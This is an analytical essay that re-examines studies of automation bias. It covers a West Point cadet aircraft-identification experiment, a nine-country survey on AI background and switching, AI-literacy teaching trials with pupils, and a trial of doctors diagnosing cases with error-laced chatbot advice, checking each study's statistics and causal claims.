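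This leaves open whether the cadets were cautious, like Lund, or discerning, like Sato. An under-reliance rate based only on people who were wrong at first would help to distinguish the two, but the 44.4% figure isn't calculated that way. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the related weakness that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the system.

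They also report that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. The same problem affects that comparison, since most of the people counted as averse had probably rejected nothing. The statistics given for it are also inconsistent with the counts. McNemar's test, which they used, compares two counts b and c by calculating:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

The formula's result can't be larger than b + c. For the cadets' counts of 20 and 229, the maximum is 249 and the formula gives about 175, but the published value is 339. For the public, the formula gives about 384, but the published value is 683. The published values must come from other counts or from a mistake. The published test of the difference in automation bias between cadets and the public does follow from the counts.

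### Switching, human advisers and the "well tested" label

Kahn and colleagues also compared how often people switched in general, without asking whether the advice was right.

| Average switching rate | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.065 | 0.116 |
| Adviser described as well tested | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| Adviser described as still in testing | 0.046 | 0.114 |
| AI algorithm | 0.065 | 0.121 |
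| Human analyst | 0.061 | 0.111 |

These rates come from the text of the paper. Its descriptive tables, which cover all rounds with advice, give rates about twice as high for both groups, 0.14 for cadets and 0.23 for the public, and it is unclear why. In both sets of figures, cadets switched a little over half as often as the public, so the comparison is more reliable than the rates themselves.

Cadets switched about as rarely for a human analyst as for an AI, and the small difference between the two advisers was not statistically significant in either group. This suggests that the cadets' behavior reflects, at least in part, a general reluctance to change their answers, and Kahn and colleagues describe it in similar terms. Lessons about the limits of AI would not be expected to make anyone more resistant to a human colleague. The main test of automation bias used only rounds with AI advice.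 Running the same test on the human analyst's wrong advice would show whether cadets are less prone to automation bias in particular or less likely to follow wrong advice from anyone.

The two groups differed most clearly in how they responded to the adviser's description. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the public's rate hardly changed. The cadets' difference was statistically significant, and an effect that large should have been easy to detect in the public sample, which was three times the size. In the full nine-country sample, which includes older and less educated people, the description made a significant difference.

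Kahn and colleagues connect the cadets' response to the "justified confidence" that they say West Point aims for. Outside an experiment, it makes sense to give more weight to a system that has been tested extensively. In this experiment, however, an adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as one described as still in testing. Paying attention to the description therefore could not help cadets pick out the right advice, and only made them more willing to follow both right and wrong advice.

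The result shows that cadets noticed the description and acted on it. Both kinds of adviser were equally unreliable, so the result does not show that cadets' expectations were accurate. A fairer test would make the description informative, for example by having well-tested advisers be right 90% of the time and untested ones 60%. Researchers could then see whether adjusting to the difference improved cadets' accuracy more than the public's.

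### What the cadets thought of AI

After the ten rounds, participants said how far they agreed with seven statements about AI. The figures below show net agreement, which is the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial applications | 87.7 | 72.5 |
| AI is exciting | 79.5 | 61.6 |
| AI is dangerous | 36.2 | 16.2 |
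| AI is sinister | −32.8 | 6.9 |
| AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −6.9 | 26.6 |

Both groups also said they were interested in using AI in daily life, with net agreement just over 50. Cadets were thus both more enthusiastic and more worried about AI. The statement about accuracy is the most relevant to the experiment, because people who doubt that AI is more accurate than humans have less reason to give up their own answer. But the participants answered after doing the task, and receiving bad advice may have influenced their answers. The public answered in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when fewer people had used a capable AI system.

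When Kahn and colleagues combine the seven statements into one measure of trust, the groups score almost the same, at 0.61 and 0.59. They report this gap as highly significant, with a t-statistic of 5.52, but their calculation counts each person ten times, once for every round, although trust was measured only once. Correcting for this means dividing the statistic by roughly the square root of ten, which lowers it to about 1.7, below the usual significance threshold of about 2. They say their results are consistent when they count each respondent once. The gaps in AI knowledge and background are large enough to remain clearly significant after the correction, but the gap in overall trust probably isn't. Cadets and civilians therefore behaved quite differently when the AI's advice was wrong, despite having similar general trust in AI.

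### Errors the experiment could not detect

The experiment tested only commission errors, because the absence of advice could not mislead participants. In the rounds without advice, participants knew their team was out of contact, and they could not revise their answers. To test omission errors, researchers might give participants a display that normally flags hostile aircraft, leave one unflagged, and record how many participants notice it.

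Some of the commission errors in the experiment may not have been automation bias. Kahn and colleagues chose the easier rounds because the pictures contained enough information to check the advice, but people could only check it if they knew how to read the pictures. The public's practice scores averaged 52%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If everyone had guessed on all five practice pictures, the average would have been 50% and the standard deviation about 22 points. Many people in this comparison group may therefore never have learned the task.

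Someone who is guessing can quite reasonably accept the answer of an AI that is said to have been extensively tested. Some of the public's errors may have happened this way, in which case the cadets' lower rate would be partly a matter of skill. The cadets' advantage remained after the regression adjusted for practice accuracy, but five practice pictures give only a crude measure of how well a person can identify aircraft.

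### How the authors and the press interpreted the results

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are better calibrated in their views of AI and less susceptible to automation bias. The claim about automation bias is well supported for this task. Calibration is a stronger claim because it also requires people to accept advice when it is right, and the experiment does not establish whether cadets did so more often than the public. Kahn and colleagues are not entirely consistent about calibration, since they count the cadets' greater knowledge of AI and their response to the "well tested" label as support for H3, then report that the direct comparison of aversion rates goes against it.

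The paper says its results suggest that West Point's training makes appropriate use of AI more likely, though the authors "cannot definitively prove that" and the causal mechanism is beyond the paper's scope. Its conclusion goes further, saying the results suggest that educational interventions and training can mitigate some of the biases associated with these systems. But the experiment did not train anyone. It compared cadets with people who differed from them in many other ways, including nationality, skill at the task and the year they took part.

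They also warn that some risk would remain even if officers were well calibrated. If an army's standard procedures call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants, the army could act on wrong advice even when no individual is biased. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory, since their own experiment tested people one at a time.

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In *AI for Military Support*, Schneier (2026) quotes the abstract of a later study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, which found strong evidence of algorithm aversion instead.

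Defense One's coverage went further than the paper. It reported in its headline that West Pointers "can be trained" to evaluate AI better. It described an automation bias error as trusting "a mistaken chatbot", although participants saw only a short message with a recommendation and never conversed with an AI. It also reported that cadets were more likely to judge AI output by "the tool's own confidence indicators", but the message described only how much testing the adviser had been through, in the same terms for humans and machines, and did not indicate confidence in a given answer. The article's figures for enthusiasm about AI present net agreement as the percentage of people who agreed.

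Michael Horowitz was more cautious, telling Defense One that the study suggests training military personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias "could be effective".

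## Whether the curriculum explains the cadets' result

Whether West Point's teaching made cadets err less depends partly on how often the same cadets would have erred without it. Nobody can observe that, so the 702 members of the public serve as the comparison. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the training made the difference. The comparison would prove it only if the cadets would have behaved like the public sample had they gone to ordinary universities, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

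### Who goes to West Point

Garnett (2025) notes in *Officers and Civilians* that researchers usually explain differences between soldiers and civilians either by self-selection (certain kinds of people join the armed forces) or by socialisation (service changes the people who join). Matching on age and university attendance does not control for whatever leads someone to apply to a military academy, get in and stay until the third year. Cadets were also more likely to be studying science or engineering, and what they were good at in school probably explains some of that difference.

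Some differences are present on the first day of training. *Attitudes and opportunities* (2008) compared how students entering the US Naval Academy and a national sample of high-school seniors saw opportunity and equality in military work. It considers both self-selection and anticipatory socialisation, in which people take on the attitudes of a group they expect to join. A future officer might similarly start taking military tasks seriously before training begins.

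A single survey of people already at an academy can't show whether the curriculum shaped their attitudes. Brooks, Robinson and Urben (2022), in *What Makes a Military Professional?*, asked 1,468 West Point cadets about political neutrality and relations with civilian leaders. About a quarter followed professional norms when it was convenient and dropped them when they clashed with their party loyalties. Military Times' *First survey of West Point cadets' attitudes about civil-military relations raises concerns* (2020) reports that 28% of the cadets indicated they would not resist civilian orders that threatened democratic traditions. Jim Golby, a former West Point instructor, told the paper that he expected those cadets "came in with those attitudes". He may be right, but the survey covered only second- and third-year cadets, so, like the aircraft experiment, it has no measurements from when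 the cadets arrived.

Differences that predate training can also outlast it. In *The moral foundations of restraint*, Bell, Gift and Monten (2022) surveyed future officers in 12 ROTC battalions and found that Democrats and Republicans differed over the protection of civilians in war. Part of the gap remained after sustained military training.

### Skill at the task

Cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, and the public got 52%. A person with no other information should follow an adviser who is more accurate than they are, so the same advice could seem worth following to the public but not to the cadets.

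Suppose everyone believes that a machine described as having had "extensive testing" is right 70% of the time. Someone who is right 52% of the time should switch in every disagreement, and someone who is right 77% of the time should never switch. If they do this, then when the machine is wrong, the first person gives up every right answer and the second gives up none, although both have the same opinion of the machine. The first person overrates the machine, which was in fact right only half the time, but the description encouraged that mistake, so it would be odd to call this automation bias.

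Horowitz and Kahn found that more skilled people switched less among the 9,000 adults from whom the comparison group came. Those who got no practice pictures right later switched in over 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. After adjustment for age, sex, education and country, each extra right answer was associated with a drop in switching of about 1.1 percentage points. Cadets got 1.25 more pictures right than the public on average, which predicts a difference of only 1.4 points. The actual difference was about nine points, as cadets switched in 14% of all rounds with advice and the public in 23%.

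But five pictures are a very short test. If all 9,000 people had been equally able, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 1.12 pictures, and the actual figure was 1.21. On that basis, only about a fifth of the variance in scores reflects real differences in ability. Switching would then be about five times as strongly related to ability as to scores, and ability could account for roughly seven of the nine points.

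Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, because participants saw their results. The better estimate is 1.4 points if people were responding to the score they had seen, and seven points if they were responding to how clearly they could recognise each aircraft. Both calculations are rough, but together they leave open the possibility that most of the cadets' advantage was skill at recognising aircraft. West Point may have taught some of that skill. If so, the lesson for other armies would be to teach people the job, whether or not they also teach them about AI.

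### Three years, nine countries and more men

Chatbots came into everyday use in the three years between the two surveys. Kahn and colleagues give three reasons for thinking the gap is harmless. Identifying the aircraft does not depend on technological knowledge. The average person's understanding of AI may not have changed much, especially outside the United States. Even if it has, the average person would still be a beginner, so the researchers would expect the same result today.

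The first reason concerns people's ability to do the task, but the worry is about how they react when an AI disagrees with them. The other two are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that some of the cadets' greater AI background is "undoubtedly" due to greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. A better reply, from the paper's results, is that cadets were about as reluctant to switch for a human analyst as for an AI, and experience with chatbots would hardly make anyone wary of a human analyst.

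Nationality is harder to dismiss. All the cadets attended an American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn adjusted for country in their analysis of the 9,000, but country is not among the six characteristics in the cadet regression. One check would be to compare the cadets with only the young Americans in the comparison group. If each country contributed equally, there were about 78 of them, and they would have received wrong AI advice in about 88 of the easier rounds. Even if they made errors in 18% of those rounds, as the whole group did, the difference from the cadets would only narrowly reach statistical significance.

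The difference in the share of women probably matters less. In the 9,000-person sample, women switched about 3.5 percentage points more often than men when the adviser was an AI. The share of women was 29 points lower among the cadets than among the public, which predicts about one point of the gap in switching.

### Volunteers and attention

Unlike the course, the survey was voluntary, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it. Under the pessimistic assumption that the cadets who did not take part would have followed wrong advice as often as the public (18%), the rate for everyone invited would have been about 13.5% instead of 8%. The cadets would still have done better than the public, but by about 4.5 percentage points instead of 10.

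The cadets' attention to the task may explain more of their result than the curriculum does. Their course director asked them to take part, so some may have felt that they ought to do the task properly, even though they earned course credit for completing it regardless of accuracy. Members of the public had no such relationship with the polling company.

Random clicking can look like automation bias. Someone who picks both answers at random will switch from the right answer to the wrong one in a quarter of rounds, which counts as following the advice if the advice was wrong. If a quarter of the public did this and the rest behaved exactly like cadets, the public would have switched in 23% of rounds, as they did, and followed wrong advice in about 12% of cases. They actually followed it in about 18%, so random clicking would explain less than half of the gap between the public and the cadets.

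Kahn and colleagues could test this with the data they have. An attentive person has little reason to change an answer the adviser has just confirmed, so how often each group made such changes would be a good measure of carelessness.

### What the regression can show

The regression is the best evidence that the cadets' advantage is not explained entirely by who took part. After adjustment for the five other characteristics, the coefficient for being a cadet is −0.937 (standard error 0.371). A real difference is likely, but its size is very uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the cadets' odds of error runs from about 19% to about 81% of the public's. In a simpler linear model, the difference is 10.5 percentage points (standard error 3.9).

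| Characteristic | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadet | −0.937 | 0.371 |
| AI background | 0.069 | 0.116 |
| Practice accuracy | −0.067 | 0.120 |

Neither AI background nor practice accuracy has a significant coefficient, and adjusting for the five characteristics hardly changed the result. The recalculated error rates of 7.8% and 18.0% correspond to an unadjusted coefficient of about −0.96. However, the regression can't rule out that skill or knowledge of AI contributes to the cadets' advantage.

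One problem is that the data identify cadets perfectly but measure skill and knowledge of AI only roughly. When a rough measure misses part of a real difference between the groups, the West Point coefficient includes that part.

Skill also affects these errors in two opposite ways. Better observers are less willing to switch, but they have more right answers to abandon. Suppose one observer is right at first in 52% of rounds and gives up 35% of those answers when the advice is wrong, while a better observer is right at first in 77% and gives up 24%. Both make the error in 18% of wrong-advice rounds. In this example, skill cuts over-reliance by about a third, but the regression would show no relationship. A better analysis would include only rounds in which the first answer was right.

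The regression is mild evidence against AI knowledge as the explanation for the cadets' result. The standard errors suggest that Kahn and colleagues rescaled the knowledge index so that one unit is one standard deviation, which is roughly the gap between cadets and the public. The estimate therefore implies that the cadets' greater AI background went with slightly more errors. At the favourable end of the confidence interval, that background would have cut the odds of an error by about 15%, while being a cadet was associated with a 61% reduction. If AI education protected cadets by raising their score on this index, it explains little of their advantage.

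The curriculum could have protected the cadets in ways that the index misses. The index combines two quiz questions with questions about programming, degree subject, use of common applications and where people had heard about AI. One quiz question covers which types of AI exist, and neither covers when an image classifier is likely to fail. The regression also assumes that each increase in AI background has the same effect on the odds, whereas Horowitz and Kahn found that switching rose and then fell as AI background increased. Cadets made only 20 errors, too few to show whether the best-informed cadets did better than the rest.

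The model's pseudo R-squared, a measure of how well it predicts errors, is only 0.024. Low values are common when the outcome is a single yes-or-no decision, and they do not invalidate the coefficient for cadets. But the measured characteristics barely predict who will make an error, so the model does little to explain why cadets made fewer errors.

### Comparing new cadets with experienced ones

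The most practical way to separate the effect of education from that of selection is to give the same test to first-year and final-year cadets. Both groups chose West Point and got in, but only the final-year cadets have had most of the teaching. First-year and final-year students at a civilian university should take the test too, to show how much people change over four years without officer training. The estimated effect is the change among cadets minus the change among civilians. If errors fell from 16% to 8% among cadets and from 18% to 16% among civilians, the estimate would be a reduction of six percentage points.

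Andrew Bell used this design to study whether officer training changes attitudes to the law of war. For *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war?* (2024), he surveyed 1,126 trainees who were starting or finishing at West Point, in ROTC or at Officer Candidate School. One question was whether they would risk their own unit's safety to limit civilian deaths. At the start, trainees in all three programmes were ambivalent or put their unit first. By the end, West Point cadets had shifted markedly towards protecting civilians, while the others had changed slightly or not at all. Civilian students did not change, which suggests that growing up alone does not explain the West Point shift.

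Ratner, in *How to Train Your Dragoon*, reports that first-year cadets at West Point and in ROTC held fairly similar views, so prior differences probably don't explain the later gap between them. Bell (2022), in *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint*, concludes that changing such preferences may take intensive socialisation. If the same is true of reliance on machines, a few AI lessons spread over several core courses may do little to change it.

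Bell's design has three weaknesses. Bell compared different people at the beginning and the end, so attitudes could seem to change just because some cadets left. Testing the same cadets twice would solve this if the researchers tracked who left. West Point also differs from ROTC in more than hours of instruction, because cadets live there for four years, largely apart from civilian life. Finally, Bell asked trainees what they would do, whereas a test of automation bias observes what people do.

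Bell's separate survey of combat veterans includes a check on whether West Point simply attracts stricter people. Veterans reported that unit leaders from West Point enforced the law of war more than other leaders did, but there was no significant difference in how strictly they enforced other rules. Stricter people would probably have enforced all the rules more strictly. A test of automation bias could include a similar check by also giving participants advice from a human analyst.

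### Using admissions and the timetable

If an academy ranks applicants by a score and admits everyone above a cut-off, those just above and just below it are nearly the same. Researchers could test both groups several years later and attribute a jump in performance at the cut-off to attending the academy. This comparison deals with selection better than comparing first-year and final-year cadets does, but it works only if the score decides admission. It shows the effect for borderline applicants, who may not be typical. It also compares the whole academy with whatever the rejected applicants did instead, which for some might be ROTC.

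An academy could isolate the effect of a particular course by staggering it. It could teach a new module to half its classes in the autumn, test everyone at the end of the autumn, and teach the other half in the spring. Every cadet would still get the teaching, and if the order were chosen at random, this would be a randomised trial. West Point's replacement of CY105 with AI105 offers a weaker test because the whole first-year class changed course at once. Cadets who arrived in 2025 had also grown up with different AI tools from those who arrived in 2024.

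West Point has already allowed instructors to randomise conditions in its classrooms. For *The impact of computer usage on academic performance* (2017), Carter, Greenberg and Walker prohibited computers in randomly selected classrooms of an introductory economics course. Final exam scores were 0.18 standard deviations lower where computers were allowed. The trial included 726 second-year cadets in 50 classes, according to The Cite's *To Ban or Not to Ban Computers* (2016). Some classes banned all devices, some allowed unrestricted use, and others allowed only a tablet lying face up on the desk. A trial of AI teaching could also compare three versions, for example the standard course, a lecture on automation bias, and practice with advice that is sometimes wrong.

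### How many cadets it would take

Suppose that the module is expected to cut commission errors from 12% to 8%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. The number of wrong-advice judgements needed in each group is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With error rates of 0.08 and 0.12, the expression in square brackets is 0.1792 and the squared difference is 0.0016, which gives about 880 judgements per group if every judgement is independent.

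In Kahn and colleagues' format, each cadet received wrong AI advice in only about 1.1 of the easier rounds on average, so collecting 880 judgements per group would take 800 cadets per group. Their experiment produced about 258 such judgements from cadets. A study with 258 per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 16% to 8%, but would probably miss a smaller one.

Giving each cadet more wrong-advice cases reduces the number of cadets needed, but each additional case adds less information because one person's answers tend to be alike. The required number of judgements must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases per person and r is the correlation between one person's answers. With ten cases each and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, so each group would need about 2,460 judgements, which 247 cadets could provide. Assigning whole classes instead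 of individuals would raise the number again, because cadets who share an instructor also tend to give similar answers. A trial with two groups might still need little more than the 529 cadets whom the course director emailed in 2025, as long as nearly all of them took part.

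## Knowledge of AI and reliance on it

Drawing on the Dunning–Kruger effect, Horowitz and Kahn expect people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and only the well informed to come close to calibrated reliance. The main evidence for this pattern is their nine-country survey. If they are right, a short course could increase reliance on AI before further training reduced it.

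### The nine-country curve

Participants did the aircraft task that the cadets later did. Horowitz and Kahn published the study in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. Their AI background score runs from 0 to 1 and combines knowledge (the two quiz questions), familiarity (where people had heard about AI) and experience (programming and use of applications that people recognised as AI). Familiarity and experience each counted for two-fifths of the score. Knowledge counted for only a fifth because the quiz was so hard that only 25 of 9,016 respondents got both questions fully right.

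Horowitz and Kahn then estimated how often people at each level switched after AI advice, adjusting for characteristics such as age, education, country and practice accuracy.

| Measure | Switching at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined score | 20% | 25% | 16% |

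All four measures rise and then fall, as the theory predicts. The biggest rise is ten percentage points, for familiarity, which requires only that people have heard of AI. The rise for quiz knowledge is three points.

Task difficulty mattered about as much as the person's background. People switched 3.5 points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. These rounds always came last, so tiredness or practice may explain part of the increase. Describing the adviser as well tested raised switching by 1.7 points for an AI and 1.6 for a human analyst.

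Describing the AI as well tested or still in testing had more influence on people whose general trust in AI was above the median. People who had got every practice picture right switched about 20% of the time for a well-tested AI and 16% for one still in testing, while those who had done badly in practice treated the two alike. Cadets also did well in practice and paid attention to the description, so their response may be due more to their skill at the task than to anything they had learned about AI.

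### The upper end of the curve

The theory depends on how the best-informed people behave, and the survey included very few of them. The 25 people with perfect quiz scores would have received about 110 rounds of AI advice in total. The 16% figure for the highest level of knowledge is therefore mostly extrapolated from people who knew less.

The combined score has a similar problem, which the published coefficients reveal. If B is a person's AI background, the log-odds of switching differ from those of someone with no background by:

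1.289B − 1.547B²

This expression is largest when B is 0.42. When B is 1, it gives a switching rate of 16%, which matches the published figure for the highest background. But the highest score in the sample was 0.86, so the 16% rate doesn't describe any participant. At 0.86, the expression gives just under 20%, about the same as for people with no background.

The position of the peak is also uncertain. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so in this model more background went with more switching for most of the sample. Horowitz and Kahn's plot of the unadjusted averages peaks much earlier, near the mean score of about 0.22. The cadets' average of 0.41 would put them almost exactly at the model's peak, yet they switched little more than half as often as the public, so something else affected their switching more than the effect the curve describes.

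The regression also uses only 26,214 of the 39,903 rounds with AI advice, apparently because some respondents did not answer the questions about politics or attitudes to AI. Those who replied "don't know" about AI may well have been those who knew least, so the lower end of the curve may be missing some of the people it is supposed to describe.

A more basic problem is that the curve combines switches after right advice with switches after wrong advice, so it does not measure over-reliance. Horowitz and Kahn do report one result on the quality of switches. Among people who got fewer than three practice pictures right, the share of answer changes that went from wrong to right, rather than from right to wrong, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Better-informed people could have been better at recognising good advice, but random switching could also produce these scores.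 When advice is right half the time, people who switch at random will score exactly the percentage of their first answers that were wrong, so a group that was wrong at first 70% of the time would score 70%.

### Other explanations for the curve

The survey compares different people rather than following the same people as they learn. Those with a strong AI background may also be more careful, or more used to relying on their own judgement. Expertise in the subject can also change reliance, even without knowledge of AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, tutors made more errors than online workers when the AI was right, in three of the formats used to present its advice.

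Luck can also produce Dunning–Kruger patterns. Suppose everyone taking a ten-question test can get five right and expects to. Some will get three through bad luck and look overconfident, while others will get seven through good luck and look too modest, even though all of them judged their ability correctly. This effect cannot have produced the nine-country curve, because Horowitz and Kahn did not compare people's scores with those people's estimates of how well they understood AI. Without that comparison, the survey also cannot show that overconfidence caused the rise in switching.

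Careless answers are a more plausible source of error. Someone who clicks at random tends to get a middling background score and switches in half of all rounds. If everyone else switched 20% of the time whatever their background, and one in six people in the middle of the scale clicked at random, the switching rate there would be 25%. Horowitz and Kahn could check this by fitting the same curve to rounds with a human analyst. A similar hump in the middle would suggest that knowledge of AI was not the cause.

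Other research doesn't fit the curve neatly at either end. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those "extremely familiar" with it. According to the curve, the first group should have been wary. At the other end, *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* (Neuroscience News) reports a study in which AI-literate users of ChatGPT overestimated their own performance more than novices did. Overrating one's performance is not the same as accepting wrong advice, but people who have become well calibrated would not be expected to do it.

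### Experiments that teach people about AI

*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) examined how teaching people without technical training about machine learning affects their reliance on it. According to Puppart and Aru, Chiang and Yin found in 2021 that a short written warning that AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. Morrill and Noetel reported in 2023 that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

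Puppart and Aru's own lesson was less successful. In October 2024 they randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read either the lesson or a control text that briefly introduced ChatGPT. The lesson explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of text, showed examples of its mistakes and gave advice on using it. Pupils spent about four minutes on the lesson.

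Everyone then tried eight maths puzzles, each shown with an answer from ChatGPT. Half of these answers were wrong. Pupils first decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer. If they refused, they had to choose from four other answers, so refusing a right answer guaranteed a mistake. Pupils did not give their own answer before seeing ChatGPT's, so the rates below cover all the advice they saw, not just advice that differed from their own answer.

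| | Lesson (19 pupils) | Control text (17 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected right advice | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Accepted advice overall | 55.9% | 68.4% |
| Acceptance of right advice minus acceptance of wrong | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |

The rise in rejected right advice was statistically significant, but the fall in accepted wrong advice was not. Taken at face value, these results mean the lesson made pupils more suspicious and worse at telling good advice from bad. Puppart and Aru doubt that general suspicion explains the result, because it should also have reduced acceptance of wrong advice. But their sample is too small to rule out that explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accepting wrong advice runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13, so the true fall could be as large as the 18-point rise in rejecting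 right advice.

Puppart and Aru also slightly compromised the random assignment by removing five pupils who had spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson, without applying an equivalent rule to the control group. This should have made the lesson group more conscientious on average, which makes its poor results more surprising.

Pupils who spent longer deciding accepted wrong advice less often, but they also rejected right advice more often, so taking more time did not clearly help them either. This pattern would appear if pupils who thought for longer usually rejected the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

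Simply urging people to be suspicious has had similarly poor results. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, from the German research centre TRR 318, describes two image-classification experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which the AI's advice got worse over time. Telling participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

A longer lesson with practice produced better results in France. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 pupils in the school years for ages 13 to 15, of whom 76 had attended a two-hour workshop. In the workshop, pupils learned how language models work and fail, discussed faulty answers, then practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, checking the result and trying again. Two days later, the pupils worked on six science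 problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Workshop pupils rejected more poor prompts without rejecting significantly more good ones. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answer was correct also depended more on the quality of the prompt, as they should have. The pupils seem to have been better at telling good prompts from poor ones, rather than just more cautious, but the evidence is not conclusive, because the difference between the groups on a standard measure of that ability was not statistically significant.

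Clerc and colleagues also could not assign pupils at random. Whole classes took the workshop or not depending on the timetable, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the test. Nobody measured the pupils' science ability beforehand. Accepting a poor prompt is a different mistake from accepting a wrong answer, so the study does not give a rate of over-reliance that can be compared with the Estonian one.

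Other trials measured knowledge or intentions instead of reliance. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a study of persuasion, 141 adults played the part of a language model in training and afterwards rated their own AI literacy higher than 133 controls rated theirs. Trust in AI fell in both groups, so learning about AI cannot fully explain the fall. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to see an animation, a set of images or neither. Both the animation and the images made people less willing to ask ChatGPT risky health questions but did not affect their willingness to ask safer ones. This selective caution is encouraging, but the trial did not test whether people could recognise a wrong answer.

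### What to expect from a short course

None of these experiments found that a short lesson made people follow more wrong advice. The two earlier texts reduced over-reliance. In Estonia it fell slightly, though the result doesn't rule out a rise. The French pupils became less accepting of poor prompts. The clearest harm was that people in Estonia rejected more correct advice, the opposite of what the curve predicts for beginners.

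Even if the curve is correct, the initial rise in switching would be tiny for most people. By the formula above, a course that raised someone's score from the average of 0.23 to the peak at 0.42 would increase switching from about 23.7% to 24.6%. Detecting that change would take roughly 30,000 judgements in each group, far more than any of these classroom studies collected. Switching would not fall back to its starting level until the person's score reached about 0.60, and few people in the survey scored that high. On this evidence, an academy has little reason to fear that an introductory course will make cadets too trusting, or to expect that general knowledge of AI will do much to protect them from over-reliance.

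The content of the teaching may matter more than the amount. Chiang and Yin's 2021 text described a specific situation in which AI performs badly, and the French workshop had pupils practise checking answers. The Estonian text described ChatGPT's failings in general, which gave pupils a reason to doubt it but little help in deciding when. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends fitting such teaching to what users already know, and suggests plain summaries of how well a system is likely to perform. An officer could learn, for example, how often a particular system misidentifies aircraft and in what conditions.

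No experiment has yet tested the curve directly. To do so, researchers could randomly assign people with almost no AI background to no teaching, a two-hour class or a full course, then compare how often each group accepted right and wrong advice. The predicted rise for such people is nearly five points, which researchers could detect with about 1,260 independent judgements per group. If Horowitz and Kahn are right, those who took the two-hour class should follow wrong advice most often.

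## AI-literacy training tested on doctors

The teaching experiments with pupils and members of the public lasted between a few minutes and two hours, and nobody suffered from a wrong answer. Doctors are a closer comparison for officers, since they train for years and their mistakes can kill people. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial to measure how far a chatbot's errors would mislead doctors in Pakistan who had already taken a course on AI. The errors lowered their scores, but every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the result cannot show how much the course helped.

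### Twenty hours of teaching, then planted errors

The course lasted 20 hours and covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists a minimum of 10 hours of instruction for taking part, with hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating answers. It does not specify whether that practice included advice with deliberate mistakes.

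*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results of a trial run between June and August 2025. Each of 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wished, diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to get the recommendations unaltered and 22 to get versions with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. The errors were subtle, but the researchers intended a trained doctor to be able to identify them. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

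| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The reasoning score covers the whole answer, so the 14-point gap does not measure how often doctors followed wrong advice. Doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. In the scheme MedPath reproduces, the most likely diagnosis earned up to 18 points and most other items earned one. If each diagnosis came with one finding for it and one against, the maximum was 30, so the most likely diagnosis made up 60% of the score. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave it 2 points out of 23 on the same assumption,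 or about 9%. The heavier weighting makes the score much more sensitive to a single wrong diagnosis. It probably affects the size of the 14-point gap, but it cannot have created the effect, because there is also a gap on the most likely diagnosis alone.

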